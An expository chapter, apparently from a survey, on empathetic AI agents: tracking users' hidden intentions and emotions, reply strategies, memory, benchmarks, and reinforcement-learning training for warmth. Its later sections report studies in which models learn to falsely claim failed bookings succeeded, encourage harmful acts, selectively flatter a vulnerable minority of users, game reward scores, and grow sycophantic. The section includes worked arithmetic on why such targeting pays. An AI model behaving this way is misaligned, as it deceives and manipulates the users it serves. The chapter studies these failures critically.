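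### Unstated goals in conversation

In the flight task, a user's preferences never change, but a person in conversation may want comfort at first and advice ten minutes later. A program that treats the goal as fixed will let the early evidence for comfort outweigh the later evidence for advice.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Talk*, tested how well 17 language models follow changes in users' emotions and unstated intentions. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, played users with their own personalities and updated their emotion and intention at every turn. Before each reply, the tested model had to choose the user's current intention from eight categories and the emotion from 15. The conversations lasted up to ten turns. The researchers used two sets of personas, one based on demographic details and the other on longer descriptions drawn from real users' conversations.

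On the first set, Claude Opus 4.7 identified the unstated intention in 34% of turns and the emotion in 25%. On the second, the figures were 42% and 20%. DeepSeek V4 Pro identified 80% of the intentions in the second set, while models in the Doubao Seed and Qwen3.5 families identified 8% to 15%, about the same as random guessing. Letting models reason before answering raised one Gemma 4 model's accuracy by 47 percentage points on the longer descriptions, though gains on the demographic personas were small.

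These figures probably reflect disagreement about the labels as well as failures of understanding. When tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified fewer than half of the intentions that it had itself assigned while playing the user. A model could also help users without naming their intentions correctly. Seed 2.0 Lite, from the low-scoring Doubao family, had the highest success rate on the second set. Gemini 3.1 Pro, again the judge, decided that Seed 2.0 Lite had helped 89% of users reach their final goal, so this result also depends on one model's interpretation of what users want.

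The models differed in how well they tracked intentions, but most seemed similarly empathetic. Their average empathy ratings differed by less than half a point on a five-point scale, except for GPT-5.5, which scored much lower.

Users also keep some feelings and goals to themselves. *EmoHarbor* (Ye, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who have each given a bad presentation. "Don't be too hard on yourself" might comfort one of them, while the other, a perfectionist, might feel that it belittles her sense of responsibility. In the study, 100 simulated users, whose private thoughts, emotions and goals changed after each reply, talked to 20 language models that could see only the conversation. The simulated users rated GPT-4o 3.70 out of 5 for empathy but 2.79 for how well its responses suited the particular user. Gemini 2.5 Pro received 4.45 and 3.61.

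Ye and colleagues conclude that language models consistently fail to adapt their support to the individual, but their results are more mixed, since GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly higher for suitability than for empathy. They also compared automatic ratings with those of people who had talked to five of the models. When a language model read only the conversation, its suitability ratings correlated at 0.28 with the participants' own. The correlation rose to 0.44 when the model also received the person's profile and a simulation of their private thoughts. Part of what makes a reply suitable is evidently missing from the conversation, and even the better ratings are only a rough guide to what users think.

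Another difficulty is that people often want several things at once and mention only some of them. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. The chatbot immediately empties the customer's current account, which leads to overdraft fees. The customer had wanted to pay by credit card at the end of the month but hadn't said so.

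Sikes and Sreedharan tested this problem with planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks or directing delivery drivers. Each language model received the plan the user expected it to follow and an incomplete list of the user's goals, and had to name all the goals. Qwen3.5-27B, generally the best model, found between 44% and 75% of the goals missing from the list with the better of two prompts, depending on the type of puzzle. It found every missing goal without adding false ones in only 15% to 56% of puzzles. Partial success may not be enough, because a chatbot that gets a payment's amount and date right can still charge the wrong account.

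None of the models asked a question unless told to. This is weak evidence of how they usually behave, since they were prompted to name the goals and had little reason to do anything else. When the researchers had models ask questions and used another language model to answer for the user, performance improved greatly on some types of puzzle.

Questions are especially useful in emotional conversations because the user usually doesn't see the agent's guess and so can't correct it. In the flight task, the model learned the right answer after every round, but the candidate sees only the agent's reply. If the agent wrongly decides that she wants comfort, she may thank it politely and leave, and the agent may take her thanks as confirmation. It could instead ask whether she would rather talk about what happened or prepare for Thursday. Her answer may change once she is calmer, and what she wants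 at that moment may conflict with what she wants in the long run. Still, asking one question can help more than having a good recogniser. In the flight example, an agent whose recogniser is right 80% of the time would still be wrong about one time in three if it concluded that an apparently annoyed user wanted a fast journey. It could ask her whether price or speed matters more.

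## Choosing an empathetic response

Once an agent has estimated what a user feels and wants, it has to use that estimate to choose a reply. This step is easiest to follow in an older agent with readable rules.

### An email agent with readable rules

Ochs, Pelachaud and Sadek (2008), in *An Empathic Virtual Dialog Agent to Improve Human-Machine Interaction*, built an agent that answered requests about a user's email and showed emotions on an animated face. The agent identified the user's intention from each request and deduced the user's probable emotion from what happened to that intention, rather than from facial expression or voice.

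If the agent can do what the user asked, such as read out her new messages, it infers that she is satisfied. If it can't, it infers frustration, for example when she asks it to close a mailbox that isn't open. It infers sadness if it knows of no other way for her to get what she wanted, and irritation if another way exists. If the request failed because the agent misunderstood her, it infers anger. The emotion is stronger when the result was unexpected or mattered a lot to her, and weaker when she can easily cope with it.

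These rules came from appraisal theory and from recordings of people using two voice services, one for share prices and one for Paris restaurants. The recordings contained no positive emotions, so the rule for satisfaction is based only on the theory. Programmers also had to guess in advance how much each intention mattered to the user, though anyone can inspect the numbers they chose.

The agent then displays the emotion it has inferred. When the user selects "No, it is not what I want", the agent looks angry. Its designers meant it to look angry at itself, but a user could easily think it is angry with her. The designers acknowledged that sadness might be a better choice.

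Eighteen people tried three versions of the agent, which gave the same answers and used the same set of facial expressions. One version showed no emotion, one followed the rules, and one showed the opposite kind of emotion, such as satisfaction after a failed request. The mismatched emotions made the agent seem less pleasant and more irritating, strange, cold and stressful than the agent with no emotion. Matching emotions had a much smaller benefit, making the agent seem more expressive, jovial and cheerful than the emotionless version, but not significantly more pleasant or compassionate.

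Ochs and colleagues concluded that empathic emotions improve users' perception of an agent. The experiment had 18 participants, so it could have missed a modest benefit, but its results better support the narrower conclusion that expressing the wrong emotion hurts users' perception more than expressing the right one helps. An agent that is unsure what the user feels may therefore do better to stay neutral. The camera system that Dragut and colleagues tested was wrong about three-quarters of the time, so an agent that displayed whatever emotion it detected would often look absurd.

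The email agent changed only its face, and finding suitable words is harder. The agent in *Towards an Artificially Empathic Conversational Agent for Mental Health Applications* (Morris, Kouddous and colleagues, 2018) reused replies that people had already written. It ran on Koko, a service where users describe a problem and strangers reply. The agent searched 72,785 earlier posts for one that resembled the new message, then presented a reply to that post as its own. Users rated 79% of these replies "ok" or "good", though they preferred new replies from their peers. Small differences between posts could make a reply unsuitable. For example, one user who lacked confidence with a girl he liked received encouragement addressed to a girl.

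In a separate experiment with 1,284 people, participants liked the same replies less when they believed a machine had written them. Ratings of empathy therefore depend partly on who users think wrote the reply.

### Mirroring, validating or changing the emotion

The email agent mirrors the user by displaying the emotion it infers she has. An agent can instead validate an emotion, which means accepting it as "legitimate and important", according to *HEART* (2026), a benchmark of people and language models as supporters. It can also try to change the emotion, which psychologists call regulation.

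When the candidate says she froze in her interview, an agent that mirrors her might write that it is gutted too. One that validates her disappointment might write that freezing in front of strangers is horrible and that most people would be upset. One that tries to change her emotion might point out that one bad answer rarely decides an interview, or offer to practise with her.

Mirroring works well for good news, but with anger or panic it can make matters worse. Language models seem to avoid this problem. Zhang and Zhong observed that the models tend to answer angry messages calmly. Validation is safer when the user only wants somebody to listen, but the agent may also appear to endorse the belief behind the emotion. If it tells the candidate that she is right to be furious, she may conclude that the interviewer treated her unfairly, though the agent doesn't know whether that is true. Regulation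 is the most direct attempt to make her feel better, but it also implies that her emotion is a problem to fix.

The right response therefore depends on the user's goal. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) is mainly about sympathy that displaces the practical help a user needs, but it includes a control case in which the user needs sympathy. The user is furious that a coworker took credit for their idea and says they don't want advice. A good reply must acknowledge the anger and the specific injustice without discussing how to handle the coworker. Encouragement can also be unwelcome. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) lists telling people to stay strong or keep a positive outlook among features of misattuned replies to personal troubles.

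Language models often use much the same style whatever the problem. In *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), researchers had four models, most of them small, answer 11,565 posts from people seeking advice online, and compared the answers with the community's highest-rated replies. The models used therapeutic words such as "boundaries" and "healing" heavily on every topic, while the community used them often on some emotional topics and rarely on practical ones. The variation between topics, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean, was 0.99 for the community and 0.39 for the models. Popular replies on a forum are not necessarily good advice, but the people who wrote these did at least distinguish emotional problems from practical ones.

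### Why early advice fails

A supporter can also change policy during a conversation. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, divided emotional support into stages of exploration, comforting and action. They adapted these from the psychologist Clara Hill's model, which has insight as its middle stage, where the helper leads the person to a new understanding of themselves. Liu and colleagues replaced insight with comforting because reinterpreting someone's feelings is risky for an inexperienced helper.

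During exploration, the supporter mostly asks questions and restates what the person has said. Comforting includes naming the person's feelings, reassuring them and mentioning a similar experience. During action, the supporter offers suggestions and useful information. The order is flexible, so the supporter can return to questions at any time. Most of these strategies suit an agent as well as a person, but an agent has no experiences of its own and would have to invent one.

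Advice that comes before exploration is often irrelevant, because the supporter doesn't yet know what the problem is. If the candidate had prepared for weeks but had a panic attack, immediately telling her to prepare more is useless and suggests that the agent isn't interested in what happened. Even a harmless suggestion, such as going for a walk, can cause offence this early. People in acute distress also have less attention and working memory for new information. But Liu and colleagues warn that comfort alone may not help much if the person's problem remains.

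An experiment with BlenderBot, a small conversational model that predates ChatGPT, tested the importance of timing. One version learned from human conversations which strategy to use next. Another chose strategies at random, but used each one about as often as the human supporters in those conversations had. In 100 comparisons, participants preferred the first version's support 56 times and the second's 36 times. The first also did better on the helpfulness of its suggestions, by 48 to 27, but its lead in comforting, 47 to 39, was not statistically significant. This fits the behavior of the human supporters, who offered reassurance at a fairly constant rate throughout but gave more suggestions once they understood the situation.

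In the human conversations, average distress fell from 4.04 to 2.14 on a five-point scale. However, the researchers mostly kept conversations in which distress had fallen, so the drop is weak evidence of how well the method works in general.

In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025), experts reviewed conversations between human peer supporters and a simulated client. They found that the supporters, like machines, often gave advice before they understood the client's concerns. This happened in long sessions as well as short ones, so lack of time doesn't explain it.

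### How developers shape a language model's replies

*SweetieChat* (2024) noted that language models favoured reassurance and suggestions over exploration. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo, 2026) found the same problem in later models. The researchers simulated caregivers with different personalities and ways of coping who had just learned that a relative had dementia, and had GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Medium and DeepSeek-V3.2 advise them. All four models wrote too much, wrote more than the caregivers did, and started solving problems before they had explored the situation. Another language model judged the conversations and found no clear difference between the four in how well they stabilised the caregivers' emotions.

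Developers can try to correct this with a system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before the conversation. *ESC-Judge* (2025) includes a prompt for the model to act as a supportive counsellor and work through Hill's stages. The model must invite the user to describe the problem, ask open questions and validate her feelings before it proceeds. This prompt keeps the insight stage, which Liu and colleagues considered too risky for inexperienced helpers. A system prompt can therefore give the same model a different policy, including one it may not be able to carry out well.

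Another method is to have the model reason before it replies. In *PEER* (2025), the model analyses the conversation and then chooses a strategy suited to its stage, such as a deeper question during exploration or a modest suggestion during action. This reasoning leaves a written record, a little like the email agent's rules. If the candidate receives advice too early, a developer can check whether the model misjudged the stage or chose a poor strategy. The record is less reliable than those rules, though, because a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its reply.

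### Memory and the agent's own mood

Many agents now remember earlier conversations, so an agent that knows about the candidate's interview can ask on Thursday evening how the next one went. *Toward Natural and Companionable Virtual Agents via Cross-Temporal Emotional Modeling* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Auri that also has a simulated mood, which carries over from one day to the next.

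Auri is a pet-like character in a messaging app. It chats with users and posts updates about an invented daily life, in which it might study, rest or go to a concert. The program keeps scores for Auri's energy, valence and arousal, along with 12 motivations, such as health and curiosity. Every invented activity changes the scores, and the scores influence what Auri does next:

activity score = w × (fit with bodily needs) + (1 − w) × (fit with psychological and social needs)

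The weight on bodily needs, w, is 1 − σ(energy), where σ is the logistic function. With the standard form of σ, w is 0.5 when Auri is exhausted (energy 0) and about 0.27 when it is fully rested (energy 1), so a tired Auri is more likely to choose rest. The language model also receives a description of the mood, such as "tired", and writes in a matching tone. After a nightly rest, Auri might begin the next conversation more cheerfully and refer to the day before.

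This differs from mirroring because Auri's mood comes partly from its own invented day. Auri might be in a low mood when a user is upset, and in one of the researchers' examples, a low mood makes it withdrawn and self-focused. The designers try to keep this from hurting users by having Auri prioritize listening when a user is distressed.

Qin and colleagues tested Auri with 96 people aged 18 to 26, 42 of whom compared it with a version that remembered facts but had no mood or invented life. On a scale where 3 means no change in the user's emotional state and 5 means much better, the full version scored 3.67 and the memory-only version 3.24. Participants used the full version for five days and the other for two, which may explain some of the difference.

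The other 54 people used Auri for two weeks. One group used it without its emotional component in the first week, and their average rating for emotional change rose from 3.20 to 3.93 after the researchers restored the component. The rating rose almost as much, from 3.17 to 3.83, in the group that had the complete agent throughout, so most of the improvement may have come from getting used to Auri rather than from its simulated emotion. The interviews give clearer support for memory, since 17 of 18 interviewees mentioned Auri's recall of past conversations and preferences.

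Users may like an agent that remembers them without getting better support from it. *LifeSide* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark with 2,000 simulated people, each with two to three years of life events and an average of 57 past conversations. These simulated users reveal only some of their private thoughts. The benchmark's roughly 111,000 tasks test whether an agent can recall events, understand the user, protect private information and provide emotional support. A language model that can read the user's private thoughts judges the support.

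No system scored above 37% for emotional support. Many of the models were small, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, so stronger ones might do better. The researchers also tested systems that search past conversations and give the model only the eight most relevant records. Compared with GPT-5 mini working from the full history, these systems scored 14% to 27% higher on identifying the causes of the user's distress, but 8% to 22% lower on empathy and 36% to 44% lower on helping the user manage the emotion.

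A few isolated records can evidently help an agent mention the right event without helping it respond well. If the candidate also froze in an interview in March, a reminder would be accurate but could make her feel worse unless the agent also remembered how she recovered. Memory creates a privacy risk too. The models with the full history had violation rates of 13% to 43% when tested with adversarial prompts designed to extract private information.

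### Whether good replies make good conversations

Developers often evaluate empathy by rating individual replies, which takes much less time than following a conversation for weeks. But a comforting message that works well once may be useless when repeated a fifth time. *EMPA* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that scores whole conversations by whether they meet a particular user's needs.

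EMPA represents these needs as three numbers, for understanding, comfort and help with taking action. A language model judges how much each reply advances or sets back each need. If n is the list of unmet needs and v is the list of the reply's effects, the reply's score is

ΔE = (v · n) / |n| = |v| cos θ

where |v| is the strength of the reply and θ is the angle between what it provides and what the user needs. Suppose the candidate's needs are 0 for understanding, 4 for comfort and 3 for action, so that |n| is 5. A reply that provides 2 units of comfort scores (2 × 4) / 5 = 1.6. A perceptive explanation of why interviews make people nervous, worth 2 units of understanding, scores 0 because she didn't need it. Advice that provides 1 unit of help with action but makes her feel 2 units worse scores (3 − 8) / 5 = −1. A conversation succeeds only if the total is high enough and the user either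 ends up close to having her needs met or receives consistently well-directed support.

To check that the score depends on the user, Zhang and colleagues kept 251 replies the same and changed what the simulated user needed. The score fell in 72.5% of cases, although the median fall was small. They also replaced 98 replies with emotional platitudes, motivational slogans or psychological jargon, and the score fell in 82% of cases. On a measure of strength that ignored direction, the replacements scored higher on average than the originals. An evaluator who rewards intense expressions of empathy may therefore prefer the worse reply.

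The main test used 30 scenarios, most of them difficult, and half of the simulated users were defensive. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 107, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 100 and GPT-5.2 Pro with 98, while GPT-4o scored 34. Several models in the middle of the ranking got stuck in what the researchers call "validation loops", soothing the user repeatedly without helping them move on. Some also pushed for action before the user felt understood. The best models comforted the user before turning to the problem. All of them did worst at helping resistant users take action. These results depend on simulated users and the researchers' own theory of good support, and the researchers reported only a small pilot of human checks.

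Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, studied timing over a longer period. They based simulated users on chat histories donated by 22 people and ran 14,256 simulations, each with 60 sessions between a user and an assistant that had a memory. In most simulations, the user had a crisis halfway through that involved suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety. Working with clinicians, they defined four stages of recovery and the kind of advice that suits each. For example, encouraging long-term habits is premature while someone is still in crisis, and offering only breathing exercises lags behind the needs of someone who is ready to plan ahead.

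When users returned to the subject of the crisis, 7.4% of the assistant's advice was premature, compared with 2.3% in similar calm periods. The rate was highest, at 18.4%, when the user's recovery had stalled. The assistant also missed signs of progress, especially after an anxiety crisis, when it often kept treating the user as if she were in danger.

Conventional ratings would have missed most of these failures. The assistant did something clinicians considered unproductive in only 1.8% of sessions and something they recommended in 69%. But when users did not mention the crisis again, it left out expected support in 59% to 83% of sessions, depending on the type of crisis, most often by failing to follow up or help plan next steps. Omissions were less common when users raised the subject themselves, so the assistant left much of the follow-up to users who had been in crisis.

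High ratings for single replies are therefore weak evidence of good support over a long conversation. A model that writes cruel or clumsy replies will probably also give poor support over a long conversation, so low ratings can still identify bad agents. Ratings are much less useful for choosing between agents that all write well, because those agents differ mainly in when they ask, comfort, advise and follow up. Neither EMPA nor the study by Min and colleagues compared ratings of single replies with how real users fared months later, so how closely the two are related remains unknown.

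## Training agents to be warm and to lift the user's mood

Training a comforting agent with reinforcement learning requires a reward that goes up when a user feels comforted. Collecting this feedback from real users would be slow, and the agent's early mistakes could hurt those users. Researchers therefore often use simulated users for training as well as testing.

### A simulated mood as the reward

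Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, used a simulated user's mood as the reward. Each of their users has a persona, a background story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention that the agent can't see. For example, a user may ask for an opinion about a quarrel while privately wanting to hear that she did nothing wrong. After each reply, the simulator reasons about how the reply would make this person feel, writes down her thoughts, and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100. It then writes her next message in the new mood. The conversation ends when she reaches her emotional goal, when her score drops to 0, or after ten turns. The reward is

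r = e_T / 100

where e_T is the score after the last turn, T. If the job candidate starts at 50, drops to 35 after a patronising reply and ends at 80, the conversation earns 0.8. As *EIBench* (2026) points out, a final reward can't identify which replies helped and which hurt. Its remedy is an extra reward for each turn that leaves the user less upset or more willing to engage.

Wang and colleagues call their reward "verifiable" because the simulator writes out its reasoning for every change in the score. But the score can't be checked against real feelings, because the user is simulated.

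They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model from Alibaba, on 500 scenarios involving problems such as academic stress and conflicts with other people. DeepSeek-V3 played the users. They told the model that it was chatting with a friend and should improve the friend's mood or bring the two of them closer. In the most successful version, the model also wrote out its thinking before each reply. Its score on the Sentient Benchmark, which also uses simulated users' final moods, rose from 13.3 to 79.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on the benchmark at the time, scored 82.4. The share of conversations that ended with a mood below 10 fell from 76% to 9%, and the model's score on a mathematics test fell by only about one point.

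This is a large improvement for a small model, but DeepSeek-V3 simulated the users in both training and testing, so the model may have partly learned what DeepSeek-V3 responds well to. In everyday chat, which the model had not trained on, its score rose less, from 37.8 to 62.1.

The model also praised users more often and used more of what Wang and colleagues call "deep empathy", which includes self-disclosure that agrees with the user's view. It still rarely gave advice. They describe the change as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. The candidate might get more praise for her courage but little help with the question she froze on, which would suit her only if she wanted comfort.

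Wang and colleagues also tried training with more demanding users, who revealed less about their feelings and accepted 33% of the agent's strategies instead of 52%. The resulting model did worse, scoring 66.4 on the standard benchmark. It also did worse when tested with equally demanding users, scoring 44.7 compared with 59.6 for the model trained with easier users. The researchers suggest that reserved users give a model too little feedback to learn from early in training. This is a problem because upset people are often reserved.

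### What the score leaves out

The reward depends on how the simulated user feels at the end of a short conversation. It doesn't measure whether the agent told the truth, whether its advice works the next day, or whether the other person in a quarrel had a point. An agent could earn a high reward by assuring a job candidate that she will get the job, even if she is later rejected, because the conversation ends before she finds out.

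*PERM* (2026) criticises RLVER and similar methods for judging replies from a single perspective, which tends to favour superficial empathy and pleasing the user. In an example from *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* (2026), a model trained with RLVER endorses a user's hostile account of a conflict, which makes the conflict worse, and the user's mood falls to 10. The untrained model, which only repeats general relationship advice, leaves the user at 45. This example was chosen for a paper that proposes a competing method, so it is weak evidence of how often such failures happen. The reward also worked as intended here, because the simulated user ended up unhappy. The problem is worse when endorsing a hostile account makes the user happy.

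Models can also raise a score without getting better at conversation. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a small language model judged the replies during training. The models learned to write very long replies, repeat what the other person had said, ask needless questions and be excessively polite. Adding a reward based on length led to other tricks. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, so a stronger judge would probably help. *OdysSim* (2026) reports a more blatant case from a social role-playing task, in which a model wrote into its dialogue that its relationship score should be perfect. The researchers' fix reduced the detected rate of such gaming from 20–25% to almost zero, though this doesn't count undetected tricks.

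Wang and colleagues checked for one such trick and found that their model's higher scores did not come simply from longer replies. Other researchers have tried to improve the reward itself. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues against judging every turn by the same criteria because a user's needs change during a conversation. Changing the criteria as the conversation develops could discourage an agent from soothing the candidate for ten turns, but it would not by itself stop the agent from telling her something false.

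### Approval as the reward

Before RLVER, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when developers reward a model for winning users' approval. Language models played the users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B to produce more of the replies these users liked and fewer of those they disliked, then collected new conversations with the updated model and repeated the process.

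Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip with a tool that failed, and users disliked hearing about the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. In a therapy-like setting, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs, steal or be violent.

At first, every simulated user rewarded such replies. The researchers then made most users in the therapy setting reward good advice, while a small minority still approved of harmful encouragement. Even when this minority was 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background information. It gave them harmful encouragement and treated everyone else properly. The background information hinted that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the model also learned to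 target them when the researchers removed those hints.

To see why such a small group matters, suppose ordinary users rate honesty 0.8 and flattery 0.4, while the vulnerable 2% rate honesty 0.3 and flattery 1.0.

| Policy | Rating from ordinary users (98%) | Rating from vulnerable users (2%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty to all | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.790 |
| Flattery to all | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.412 |
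| Flattery to the vulnerable alone | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.804 |

The last average is 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 1.0 = 0.804. Flattering everyone would sharply lower the ratings, but flattering only the vulnerable scores 0.014 higher than complete honesty. Because reinforcement learning reinforces behaviour that raises the average, even slightly, it can lead the agent to this policy without anyone intending it. A developer who looks only at the average will see a slight improvement.

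The policy works only if the agent can tell the two groups apart. If it flatters all the vulnerable users but also mistakenly flatters a share f of the ordinary ones, it gains 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.014 from the first group and loses 0.98 × 0.4 × f from the second, so it has a net gain only if f is below about 3.6%. An agent that remembers months of conversations with each user could probably distinguish the groups more easily than one that remembers none.

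Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. First, they mixed ordinary safety training into each round. Even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting hardly decreased. The model did score better on safety tests, so the remedy could have made developers more confident in a model that was still dangerous.

The second remedy was to have another model, GPT-4o mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm but sometimes made it subtler. In the booking setting, the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of booking. This is harder to detect, because a user will eventually discover that she has no ticket but may never realize that the model influenced her decision not to travel.

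Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original. Reading the model's reasoning was also a poor safeguard, because when the researchers had it reason before replying, it almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user.

These experiments had no real users, and the main model was small and is now old. Similar behaviour appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The results show that targeting can emerge from approval ratings under plausible conditions, but they don't measure how many real users would reward harmful encouragement.

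### When the agent can't see who wants flattery

In RLVER, the agent can't see users' hidden intentions, so it has less information for deciding whom to flatter. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined what it learns instead. The researchers found that 24.6% of RLVER's simulated users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. They trained the same Qwen model with this share set at 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50%, then tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the poster in half of the posts. Other language models judged whether each reply endorsed the poster, meaning it cleared them of blame without naming any fault of theirs. Their labels closely matched those of two human annotators.

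The original model endorsed 34% of the posters whom readers had blamed. After training without validation-seekers, the figure was 34% to 36%, and it rose by three to four percentage points for every ten points of validation-seekers in the training mix. Asking for honesty did not measurably reduce this effect. When the researchers added a request such as "if I'm in the wrong here, tell me directly", endorsement of at-fault posters still rose by an average of 11 points across the runs with the two larger shares of validation-seekers, compared with 13 points without the request.

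The model might have lost the ability to tell who was at fault, or it might simply have become readier to take the poster's side. Zhang and colleagues separated these possibilities with two measures from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the share of blameless posters the model endorses, F is the share of at-fault posters it endorses, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A high d′ means the model treats the two groups very differently, and a low c means it endorses people readily. For the original model, H was 0.61 and F was 0.34, so d′ was about 0.69. If F rose to 0.50 and d′ stayed the same, H would be about 0.75. Training with validation-seekers similarly lowered c, while d′ held steady or rose slightly, so the model distinguished the groups at least as well as before but endorsed both more often.

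The invented ratings help explain this result. If an agent can't tell users apart and must either flatter everyone or be honest with everyone, flattery does better only when more than 36% of users are vulnerable. If ordinary users rated flattery 0.7 instead of 0.4, that threshold would fall to 12.5%, well below the share of vulnerable users in RLVER. The training records suggest a similar explanation. The model rarely challenged anyone, so it seldom received a better reward for doing so. It even came to endorse 92% of the users who wanted to reflect on or analyse their problem, up from 71%.

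Changing the reward did not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues replaced the mood score with another model's rating of the whole conversation, using criteria that did not mention agreement. Training with validation-seekers still made the model endorse more posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty, probably because the rated conversations showed how pleased the validation-seekers were. The researchers also tried penalising endorsement, but the results varied between training runs.

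When the model was given each user's goal during training, it learned to target users, as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. It then endorsed at least 96% of users who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and endorsed other at-fault users less often than the original model did. Knowing what users want can therefore help an agent choose which users to be honest with, without making it more honest.

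The problem also appears in models that other researchers have released. Of six usable models trained for empathy, five were more likely than their base models to endorse posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty. The rate rose most for Kardia-R1, from 30% to 64%, and by only three to six percentage points for a released RLVER model. These models differ from their base models in several ways, so the comparison can't prove that the mix of users was responsible. The controlled experiments are stronger evidence, though they mostly used one small model and one simulator.

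### From small preferences to a sycophantic chatbot

Most large chatbots learn from people's preferences as well as from automatic scores. People compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot trains to produce replies that this model scores highly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a chatbot more sycophantic. In an idealised version of the training,

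new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

where β is the strength of the training. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the chatbot agrees with it 30% of the time. Agreement earns a reward of 0.6 and correction earns 0.5, perhaps because raters slightly prefer agreement. With β = 1, the chatbot will agree 32% of the time after training. With β = 10, it will agree 54% of the time, although the raters' preferences haven't changed.

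For weak training, the increase is approximately

β × p × (1 − p) × (average reward for agreement − average reward for correction)

where p is the original rate of agreement. With β = 1 this gives 1 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.021, or about two percentage points. If the chatbot almost never agrees with a particular falsehood, p is close to zero and training has little to amplify. The danger is greatest on questions where the chatbot already wavers, which probably include many personal ones.

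Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its original level. Zhang and colleagues did not test this penalty, so their inconsistent results with other penalties don't refute the proposal.

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, after widespread reports of excessive flattery, according to Sofroniew and colleagues. Shapira and colleagues write that public accounts of such failures blame training that gave too much weight to short-term preferences. A thumbs-up is a short-term signal because people usually give it before they find out whether the advice was any good. The episode shows that sycophancy can get past a major developer's checks and reach users, though it isn't evidence that GPT-4o singled out vulnerable people.

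Sycophancy remains common in newer assistants. *FIGS* (2026) tests for it in long conversations while trying not to penalise empathy. Failure rates were about 40% for a DeepSeek assistant, 60% for a GLM assistant and 70% for a Gemini assistant, and they hardly changed when a different model played the user. The scenarios were designed to test for sycophancy, so these rates may overstate how often it happens in ordinary use.

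### Retraining models to sound warmer

A developer can also make an agent warmer by training it to imitate warm replies, without rewarding it for users' mood or approval. Warmth here means how much an agent's wording signals friendliness, care and good intent. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this method in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*. They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and asked GPT-4o to make ChatGPT's replies warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

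The researchers compared each warm model with its original on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical knowledge. The original models got 4% to 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but most of the averages in its results are lower.

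Ibrahim and colleagues then added personal remarks to the same questions. When the user expressed sadness, the gap in error rates between the warm and original models widened from 7.4 to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and the gap narrowed to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. When users stated a false belief, the warm models had an error rate 11 points higher than the originals. In one example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees. The people most likely to want a warm agent may therefore get the least accurate answers from it.

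Because any retraining can damage a model, the researchers also trained three of the models on a control set, the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on knowledge. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length barely changed the result. Warmth training seems to have changed how the models answered some questions more than it reduced their knowledge.

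Simply instructing a model to be warm had similar but smaller and less consistent effects. The questions all had clear right answers, unlike most of what people discuss with a companion. The researchers found early evidence that warm models also side with users too often when giving personal advice, a use closer to how people use empathetic agents.

### Turning up "loving" inside a model

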